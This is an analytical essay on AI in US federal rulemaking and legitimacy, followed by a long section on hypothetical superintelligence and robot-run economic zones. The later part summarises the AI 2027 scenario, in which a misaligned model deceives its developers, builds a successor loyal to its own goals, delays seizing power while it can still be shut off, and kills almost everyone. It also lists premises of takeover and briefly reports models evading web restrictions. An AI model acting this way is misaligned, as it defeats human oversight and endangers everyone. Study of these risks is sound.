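Federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Most new federal rules therefore come from unelected officials. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure these officials must follow, and presidents have also required the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, to review the more important rules.

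| Step | What AI can speed up | What the step offers to people who object |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a proposal | Research, writing and comparison of options | Little, since the draft is not yet public |
| White House review | Summaries and checks of the cost estimates | A chance for other agencies to object |
| Public notice and comment, often 60 days | Sorting and summarising the comments | Time to read the proposal and send evidence |
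| Final rule with reasons | Drafts of the explanation and of replies | An answer to each significant objection |
| Delay before the rule takes effect, usually at least 30 days | Nothing | Time to comply or to sue |
| Court review, if somebody sues | Legal research on both sides | A judge who can cancel the rule |

An agency generally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to issue one. In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

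AI can do a great deal in the middle column, but the time in the third column is there for people outside the agency. Suppose that a rule goes through White House review twice, as a proposal and in its final form, and that each review takes the full 120 days traditionally allowed. With 60 days for comments and 30 before the rule takes effect, the total is

120 + 60 + 120 + 30 = 330 days

This total would stay the same even if AI wrote every document instantly. Reviews often take less than the maximum time, and officials can shorten them without AI. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office, cut the maximum review time to 28 days for many repeals, which lowers the total for those repeals to 146 days.

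Clark also encouraged agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules that were unlawful on their face, and promised to review those repeals within 14 days. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. The courts would have to decide whether this exception covers large numbers of ordinary repeals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that its director, Susan Dudley, who once ran the same White House office, worried that the faster reviews would reduce analytical rigour and accountability.

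### The plan to repeal half of all federal rules

In July 2025 the press obtained a DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and identify roughly 100,000 that the law did not require, so that agencies could eliminate them by January 2026. It had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. One housing department employee said the tool had made several errors.

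Deciding which rules to repeal is only the first step. If each of the 100,000 repeals had been issued as a separate regulation, agencies working at their 2025 rate would have needed about 41 years to issue them all. Agencies can repeal many rules in one document, so it would take much less time than that, but each repeal would still need reasons that could hold up in court.

DOGE designed a related tool, SweetREX, to help with these later steps. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the administration's deregulation, the plan was for SweetREX to choose rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. DOGE told the housing department that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 per cent.

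According to the presentation's estimates, legal and policy staff needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments, or about 1.3 seconds per comment, and SweetREX would need 2.4 hours. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that a former Labor Department employee said the process often took weeks even for urgent rules. The low estimate for staff understates the time SweetREX could save, but it also suggests that DOGE did not know what the staff were doing during those weeks.

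Attorneys and agency staff formally kept the final decision, but the instructions told them to treat elimination as "the default case" and to explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet. This reversed the burden that the Supreme Court had imposed in the airbag case, where the agency had to justify the repeal. A tired reviewer with hundreds of recommendations to check would find it easier to accept a rule's elimination than to defend the rule.

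FedScoop could not establish whether the housing department had repealed any rule on SweetREX's recommendation, and the department's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool. The evidence is better for the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose records confirm that it used AI to repeal guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that has challenged the administration in court. AI seems to have made the most progress where agencies already faced few procedural requirements, since guidance, which explains how an agency reads the law, usually needs no public comment and is much easier to withdraw than a binding rule.

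### Twenty-minute drafts at the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department planned to use AI to write new rules. In December 2025 a presenter showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's Gemini could draft a rule, and said it could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said staff should be able to get a draft in 20 minutes and have it ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, he said he wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

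The demonstration produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. A current model would be unlikely to omit that text. The presenter worried less about errors than his audience did because he expected staff to catch them. The department's rules help prevent aircraft crashes and gas pipeline explosions. After Trump returned to office, it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people remained to check the drafts.

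One employee remembered the presenter calling most of the explanatory text in such documents "word salad". Some of it surely is padding, but judges read it when somebody challenges a rule, and they rejected the airbag repeal because an explanation was missing.

The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished in January, and it is unclear what has happened to the plan since. Other agencies are going ahead with narrower uses. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the Treasury has reported a tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the documents. The paper predicts that AI in rulemaking will outlast this administration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New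 Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports former federal officials' warnings that courts may overturn decisions made with such tools.

### Whether AI can supply the reasons

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, ask whether agencies that rely on AI can meet the legal requirement to give reasons for their decisions. That depends on whether the AI explains a decision or makes it. An official who has weighed the evidence and decided can use a model to write up the explanation, much as officials have always used junior lawyers. Tech Policy Press objects that the Transportation Department's plan would let the model decide. Zerzan could reply that officials would still choose the subject and approve the result, but writing a draft means settling hundreds of smaller questions, such as which aircraft a rule covers and how long their owners have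 to comply.

A second difficulty would remain even if the model's arguments were excellent. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that the department had contrived it. AI makes plausible reasons very easy to produce, so a well-argued document is now weaker evidence that anyone thought the matter through. Guerra and Khlaaf made a similar objection to AI-written safety reports for reactors.

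Software is good at grouping 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule into common themes, and most of those comments may be copies of a few form letters. But the comment that ought to change the rule may be a single letter from a mechanic who has seen a part fail in an unusual way. An AI system might find that letter faster than an exhausted official would, though only if the agency asked it to look for unusual comments instead of summarizing common themes. AI also helps the public write longer and better comments, which gives the agency more to answer.

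### Acceptance and justification

These disputes are partly about law and partly about legitimacy. Social scientists who study legitimacy usually ask whether people accept a government's decisions, while philosophers usually ask whether people have good reason to. The answers can differ, because people may accept a decision after being misled or reject one that was made fairly.

The philosopher John Danaher gave the best-known argument about justification in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure or make the decisions. His argument has two premises:

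1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Heavy reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either.

If both claims are true, algorithms threaten legitimacy even when they make good decisions. Danaher distinguished worries about *hiddenness*, where officials collect and use data without people's knowledge, from worries about *opacity*, where the reasoning is too complicated to follow. He was more concerned about opacity, because a government can end secrecy by disclosing how it collects and uses data.

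So far, the American cases mainly show how hard it is for outsiders to learn how agencies use AI. Democracy Forward has sent dozens of records requests to more than fifteen agencies to find out. Even the list of DOGE's members came out through a lawsuit, and the 188 names the government supplied left out at least 19 people whom journalists had identified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This lack of transparency will matter more if agencies start to rely on models that reason better than their staff.

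Seth Lazar, another philosopher, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who govern owe explanations to the whole democratic community, as well as to the person a decision affects. Citizens need these explanations to judge whether officials are using power properly and have the authority to use it. An explanation that satisfies only an engineer would fail this test, as would a false one that many people found convincing.

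Other theories give more weight to results. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. This is the most promising theory for defenders of AI in government. David Estlund objects that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Philip Pettit adds that even a kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest the ruler's decisions.

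Experiments can measure only whether people accept AI in political decision-making. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 people that compared decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by both together. Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and its results about equally legitimate whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but they tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate.

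*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports experiments in which people thought a procedure less fair with an AI judge than with a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Public comment and written reasons provide similar things, so they might also make AI decisions seem fairer. The cases in the experiments were imaginary, though, and people may be less accepting of an AI that has refused them a pension.

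### The case against slow procedure

Slow procedure can also make a government less legitimate. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that lawyers overrate procedure as a source of legitimacy and forget that people also judge a government by whether it gets things done. While a safety rule waits for review, crashes it would have prevented can still happen. Well-funded companies are also better at using comment periods and lawsuits than the people a rule is meant to protect.

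In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, describes the same problem from inside the agencies. When she worked on California's backlog of unemployment claims during the pandemic, a claims processor kept excusing himself as the new guy, although he had been there for 17 years. His colleagues thought it took even longer to learn all the rules. Legislators and officials had added these rules over decades, often for good reasons, and had rarely removed any. Applicants who wait months for money because of the rules also have a fair complaint about legitimacy.

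AI could help here without bypassing anyone by finding rules that contradict each other, showing which ones no statute requires, and drafting a simpler version for officials to defend in public. DOGE's tool did part of this, and it is reasonable to want 200,000 regulations checked against the law. The objection is that elimination was the default and that the later steps were to be rushed. Agencies could disclose more about their AI systems in very little time, and Public Citizen cites advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies procedure, that they might do so to make the systems legitimate.

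Congress can also change the procedure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them, though it was unlikely to pass the Senate. The sixty-day comment period is customary, and if AI helped the public read a 500-page proposal in an afternoon, thirty days might serve objectors just as well. Legislatures are slow, but a shorter procedure they have approved is much harder to challenge in court than an agency's decision to skip the existing one.

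### Bureaucracies as information processors

Some enthusiasts think that AI could replace most of an agency instead of just helping it. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who helped to found both AI research and the modern study of administration, and who treated organisations as systems for processing information. No one can know everything a government needs to know, so an agency divides the work, and its forms, categories and reports reduce a complicated world to something people can act on. If that is all an agency does, a machine that processes information better should do the job better. At an AI conference in January 2026, a Transportation Department official said that many people see humans as a "choke point", and predicted that people would end up monitoring exchanges between AI systems.

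Simon's own work gives a reason for doubt. He stressed that agencies have to choose between goals that have no common measure, such as creating jobs quickly and building something useful. More computing power can show what each choice would sacrifice, but it can't determine how much weight to give a delayed flight against a small risk of a crash. Officials can give an AI system the weights, and it may apply them more consistently than people would, but somebody still has to choose them and defend the choice to the people it disadvantages.

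Bureaucrats sometimes make such choices badly, and often without telling anyone, so AI systems should be compared with real agencies, not ideal ones. If an agency published how much weight its AI system gives each consideration, the system could be easier to challenge than an official who relies on instinct. But the agencies described above have not published anything like that.

### Who needs consent

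If Danaher and Lazar are right, an agency cannot legitimately let AI make decisions that nobody in the agency can explain, even if the results are good. The agency could still use AI heavily, as long as it can explain its decisions. Better models might make it more tempting to hand over decisions that nobody there can explain.

Good results can reduce people's resistance to AI in government. People who get correct benefits within a day may stop caring how the agency worked them out, as many passengers have stopped worrying about whether a person is driving their taxi. The experiments suggest that hearings and clear reasons reduce resistance further. DOGE had little chance to show whether results would win people over, because it produced few that anyone could check. Good results also can't supply missing legal authority, so McMahon would have had to rule against DOGE even if most Americans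 had approved of the cancellations.

The same case shows how much officials can do before they need anyone's consent. Officials can cancel a grant with a letter, and a president's order opened the Treasury's systems in days. Repealing a binding rule is harder, because companies and courts keep treating it as law until the agency properly repeals it. Legitimacy therefore constrained the administration more when it needed other people to comply than when it could stop paying.

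## A superintelligence that acts outside existing institutions

An AI system that could make its own machines, energy and weapons would need people's compliance much less than any official does. Some writers expect advanced AI to bypass slow institutions by running a separate economy in which robots build the factories that build more robots. This scenario is hypothetical, since no such economy exists.

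### From automated research to robot factories

The best-known version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, although their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought progress that year could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than they described.

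The story begins with OpenBrain training AI models to do AI research, which needs nobody's permission. By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model that writes code better than any human. Together they equal 50,000 of the best programmers, each working 30 times faster than a person. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September, a better model has raised the speedup to about 50 times, and OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week.

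In October a newspaper reveals a leaked memo warning that the new model, Agent-4, may be *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House puts officials on the company's oversight committee. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue.

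In the rest of that ending to the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes the most useful adviser politicians and generals have ever had. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create *special economic zones* where they waive ordinary rules for factories that AI plans and manages. Human workers build the first factories, following the AI's instructions through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In mid-2030 an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

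| Step in the race ending | Date in the scenario | What happens to existing institutions |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | March–September 2027 | Avoided, because the work stays inside one company |
| OpenBrain keeps using a suspect model | October 2027 | Enlisted: a committee that includes officials approves |
| AI advises politicians and generals | From December 2027 | Enlisted: they come to depend on the advice |
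| Robots and factories multiply in special zones | 2028 | Avoided, with two governments' permission |
| The zones spread around the world | 2029 to early 2030 | Enlisted: governments keep granting land |
| AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | Overruled by force |

Until the last step, people in authority agree to almost everything. Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly in December 2027, but it waits because people could still switch it off. The AI Futures Project points out in a note that humans also still have nuclear weapons.

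Even in this scenario, institutions stay slow where nobody waives the rules. In late 2026, purchasing procedures delay the Pentagon's use of AI. In 2028, the FDA processes new medicines faster than ever, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors still call the speed "excruciatingly slow".

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of five competitors to OpenBrain. The two governments still create the special zones, because fear of a rival is enough to motivate them even if no AI deceives anyone. OpenBrain starts buying car factories to convert to robot production. American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might allow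 them to produce 100,000 robots a month.

### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median for the arrival of very powerful AI was 2028 when the scenario came out and about 2030 by November 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

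In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. These newer forecasts are based on the assumption that everyone goes as fast as the technology allows, so they aren't evidence about whether governments will intervene.

The scenario's predictions about technology have been more accurate than its predictions about politics. Its section on coding in early 2026 was close to what happened. But it also had China merging its AI companies under state direction in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, and public concern has not risen in the survey that Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose to track. The scenario's later steps depend mainly on what governments do, so political errors matter more for those steps than technical ones.

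The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Permission or force

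The special zones and the killing depend on different claims, and a person can accept the first set without the second. A government could grant AI an economy of its own if four things were true:

1. AI can plan and run factories, mines and building sites through robots, with little human help.
2. A government will give it land and exemptions, and investors will give it money, because they expect wealth or military strength in return.
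3. The zone can make most of what it needs and buy the rest.
4. The support lasts until the zone is large.

This would be a *bypass* with a government's authority, like Utah's prescribing pilots but on a much larger scale. It would require AI that can do what capable people do, but not a superintelligence, and the AI wouldn't need to have bad goals. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate all work, don't find the idea of an "intelligence explosion" useful. Erdil told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that he didn't expect AI to do every remote job until around 2045. Even so, both men think the economy will double every year after that.

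The outcome could also be good. Kokotajlo imagined a future in which most people's lives stayed largely the same while robot factories in nearby zones made everything they needed, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

The fourth premise depends partly on legitimacy, because a new government can cancel exemptions that the public never accepted. In the slowdown ending, the zones go ahead even though most voters want AI development to stop. But governments might come to need their voters less. Damon Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that citizens have had power over their rulers because states needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with enough oil can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Most people could therefore lose power even if robots obeyed the government perfectly.

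The version that relies on force needs nobody's consent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a bleaker account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Arguments of this kind need roughly these premises:

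1. One AI system, or several working together, gets far ahead of everyone who could resist it.
2. It can turn intelligence into physical power, for example by hacking, deceiving people or inventing weapons.
3. Nobody detects the danger and stops it in time.
4. It pursues something that conflicts with what other people want.

Bostrom supported the first premise mainly with an argument about speed. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would be far ahead before a competitor a few months behind could catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the fourth premise. They argue that developers can't choose a model's goals precisely because they train models instead of designing them piece by piece, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with the resources people are using. They also think it is easier to predict that people would lose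 than to predict how.

A *decisive superintelligence* would achieve its own goals, or its operator's, whatever existing institutions did. The operator matters because the fourth premise could be true of a person as easily as of a machine. In the slowdown ending, a few of OpenBrain's leaders consider taking over the world, and a small group could do so by secretly making the AI loyal to the group.

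The race ending combines the two versions, since the AI gains strength from the factories it is permitted and later uses that strength to take over by force. That order makes sense, because an AI that killed everyone while it still depended on people for electricity and chips would soon stop working. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for a system with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to need nothing from people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that self-sufficient AI is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

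### Why a separate economy might escape the bottlenecks

The bottleneck formula used for drug trials treats the slow step as fixed, so it applies only while nothing can replace that step. A manufacturer with 200 welders and enough work for 2,000 may have to wait years while people train. If robots can weld, it can order 1,800 of them instead, and the limit becomes how fast other factories, which can also use robots, can build them.

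Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Workers are the one input that industry can't manufacture. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to run additional factories. If machines could do the work, owners would have reason to reinvest much more, and output would compound.

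Robots may remain unable to do some tasks for a while. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Moving workers helps if ordinary workers can learn the remaining task. It helps little if the task needs a rare skill, and not at all if the slow step is a permit, because extra workers can't replace a regulator's approval.

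The zones therefore need the exemptions, because an economy that had to build all its power stations as slowly as the reactors at Vogtle could not double every year. A zone would also avoid many slow institutions, such as hospitals and universities, because it could grow without them. It would still need steel, electricity, chips and robots.

### Ten doublings

Suppose that a robot-run sector produces 0.1 per cent as much as the rest of the economy. The number of doublings *n* that it needs to catch up is

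*n* = log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 10

because ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024. Catching up takes ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one doubling a month. The calculation assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same size. If the rest keeps doubling every 20 years or so, as it does now, ten years becomes ten and a half.

For most of that time the sector would look unimportant. If it doubled every year, it would be only about 3 per cent as large as the rest of the economy after five years. In the last three years, it would grow from an eighth of the size of the rest of the economy to the same size. A legislature that waited for the sector to become large before regulating it would have very little time left.

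Binder has made the most careful estimate of how quickly a fully automated economy could double in size. He used American government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one holds. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand while making all its own inputs in the right proportions. He found that it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction times.

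A single robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself much sooner, in about six weeks. But the economy can't double that fast, because the factories, mines and power stations that the robots depend on have to double as well.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a simpler method. It estimates that American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half the capital it uses, so it would take about two years to produce its own value in new equipment. The paper then shortens this to a year or less by assuming that superhuman AI would manage factories much better. But the ratio counts breakfast cereal as well as machine tools, and a cereal factory can't make the equipment for another one. Binder's tables handle this better because they keep the industries separate.

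The AI Futures Project also estimates about a year for the zones in 2028, or less because they can trade with the existing economy. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its method and the AI Futures Project says it basically agrees with Forethought's treatment.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to grow from 0.1 per cent to equal size |
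|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots, according to Forethought | 60 years |
| Nearly 2 years | Binder, for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels | Nearly 20 years |
| 20 months | Binder, if half of output goes to people instead of growth | 17 years |
| 1 year | First estimates by Binder, Forethought and the AI Futures Project | 10 years |
| 1 month | Slower than the final speeds that Forethought and the AI Futures Project consider possible | 10 months |

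The estimates of weeks or days rest mostly on biology. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Forethought reasons that complicated machines might eventually do the same. But the fact that fruit flies have brains and reproduce quickly doesn't prove that anyone can design a machine that copies itself as fast and also makes products such as turbine blades.

A sector could start more slowly and still reach such speeds. Forethought expects costs to fall as manufacturers gain experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the number of robots initially doubled once a year, ten doublings would take between two and seven and a half years.

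The race ending seems to require even faster growth. If the zones produced 1 per cent as much as the rest of the economy at the end of 2028, matching it by early 2030 would take nearly seven doublings in about 14 months, or one every two months. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, but if output doubled once a year, there would be far too few robots to crowd people out by 2030.

The beginning would probably be slow too. Binder modelled what would happen if human-level AI arrived today, and found that total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories.

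### What robots could do in 2026

All these estimates assume robots that can replace people in factories and on building sites. In August 2026 Binder described robots that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. General-purpose language models could also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Building a factory involves much longer and more varied work, and the robots would have to be reliable. A robot that succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step job without an error only 36 per cent of the time, so it would have to notice and correct its own mistakes.

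Binder thinks that robots have lacked good control, not good hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and later began using such machines for surgery. This partly supports his claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. But the human operators had spent their lives handling objects, and an AI would have to acquire that skill some other way.

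Forethought expects it to take years to produce millions of robots, even after somebody has perfected the design. The AI Futures Project imagines factories making a million a month within about a year. By comparison, Waymo hopes to add a little over 1,100 cars a month. The AI Futures Project accepts that nobody has converted assembly lines so fast before, but it assumes that superintelligences would guide every worker by phone and track every supplier.

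### Slow sectors and fast factories

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years of growth at 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the economy would be about 16 per cent larger. Cowen was optimistic about the models themselves, but he argued that fast-improving sectors become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, so slow ones such as government come to dominate the economy. People also become the bottleneck when they work with AI. Good ideas for drugs, for example, would still have to wait for FDA approval.

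Binder answers that none of this stops factories from multiplying. He measures physical output, while Cowen predicts growth in GDP, which values goods at their prices. If robots made steel almost free, doubling steel production would add little to GDP but could double the number of tanks. So Cowen and Binder could both be right, and a government that watched only GDP might miss a rapid change in military strength.

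The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from 2026, argues for very large effects on GDP as well. He assumes AI that can do every task a person can, including physical tasks through a robot, and counts each copy as an extra worker. In the standard formula he uses,

*Y* = *A*·*K*^(1/3)·*L*^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *A* productivity, *K* capital and *L* labour. If AI doubled the supply of labour in a year, output would be 2^(2/3), or 1.59, times as large, even with no new machines or ideas. Cunningham's draft gives an increase of only a third, which understates his own case. Capital would then grow too, and before long output would roughly double every year.

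He also answers people who expect *diffusion* to take decades. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to close half the gap between its actual and potential output, or about 3.5 per cent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its original level after five years, and closing 3.5 per cent of the gap then adds more than the whole original economy produced. Actual output would soon double every year too, about four years behind potential output.

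This calculation assumes that institutions absorb more change whenever more is waiting. But a licensing board that receives ten times as many applications may decide no more of them than before, leaving a longer queue. Cunningham's reply works much better for a separate economy that doesn't wait for existing institutions.

### Experience, power and control

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that AI could become superintelligent at most things inside a data centre. He argues that models improve at what they can practise, and that for most jobs nobody has recorded people doing the work. The internet has plenty of working code, but its material on negotiating or running a company is mostly advice and commentary. Simulations can't replace the missing records if they leave out what real customers and opponents would do. Even in coding, tests can mislead. On one popular benchmark,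 human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

If Reed is right, AI has to spread through the economy before it can outperform people there, which would give existing institutions more time to respond. His objection is strongest against a sudden leap from automated research to a *decisive strategic advantage*, and weaker against zones granted by a government, because robots would gain experience there every day. The AI Futures Project accepts that Agent-5 starts with little real-world experience, but assumes that it learns much faster than people do. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

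Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence does not automatically give an AI system power. Safety depends, in their view, on how much the system can change the world, and people decide that when they give it permissions, money and equipment. Companies can restrict its access, monitor it and trust it with important work only after it has done well at less important work. A system that sought power harmfully would probably reveal this in some minor job first.

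*AI 2027* is built around two ways this arrangement could fail. An AI that understands it can behave well until it has enough power, and people who see a warning can ignore it. In the story, OpenBrain's tests detect signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, but the committee fears DeepCent more. Control of today's models is already imperfect. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of its models had worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping.

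### Whether governments would refuse

The economist Matt Clancy raised the objection, in a 2023 debate about explosive growth, that regulation could also stop a separate economy from growing. Binder expects rules to slow the robots but not stop them. If one American state banned robot factories, investors would build them in another, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a far larger industrial base. Cunningham adds that the more output a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

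Companies already look for willing jurisdictions, as Doctronic did in Utah. But governments sometimes reject profitable technologies for a long time. Most European countries grow no genetically modified crops, although farmers elsewhere have made money from them since the 1990s. Robots would be harder to reject because they could also build weapons. That danger also gives the United States and China a reason to negotiate a limit, which two governments that control most of the advanced chips could enforce more easily than two hundred could.

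The American government has shown its power over AI developers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the administration had called its scheme voluntary.

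This episode is good evidence that a state can overrule a company with offices, bank accounts and customers. It is weaker evidence about models that a company keeps for its own use, as OpenBrain does for much of 2027, and weaker still about an AI that controls its own factories. The models were available again within three weeks, so the episode doesn't show whether a government would keep a ban in place while a rival caught up.

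The withdrawal is compatible with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's scenario describes the executive branch in February 2027 as "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain. For most of that year, the scenario's government could stop the company but doesn't, for fear of losing to China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, lists something like the fight over Claude Fable, one of the withdrawn models, among the scenario's successful predictions.

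### What would stay with its owners

Even an economy that doubled every month would at first exist alongside the old one. A zone might build a power station in weeks, but the Vogtle nuclear plant would keep running as before. To run Vogtle differently, an AI would need its owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to agree, or enough force to act without their agreement.

Competition might persuade some owners to sell. A utility could sell its plant if a zone offered cheaper electricity, though the zone would need someone's power lines to reach the utility's customers. A clinic with robot surgeons could draw patients away from a public hospital, but only if the law allowed it to treat them. Even then, the hospital would keep its building, records and procedures until its managers or the government decided otherwise.

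Existing weapons would be the hardest to make irrelevant. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years early would have four times its rival's production. It could build far more drones, but a rival with nuclear missiles could still destroy the zone. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines thousands of undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. Until such an attack succeeded or the owners gave up their missiles, the old arsenals would be as dangerous as before.
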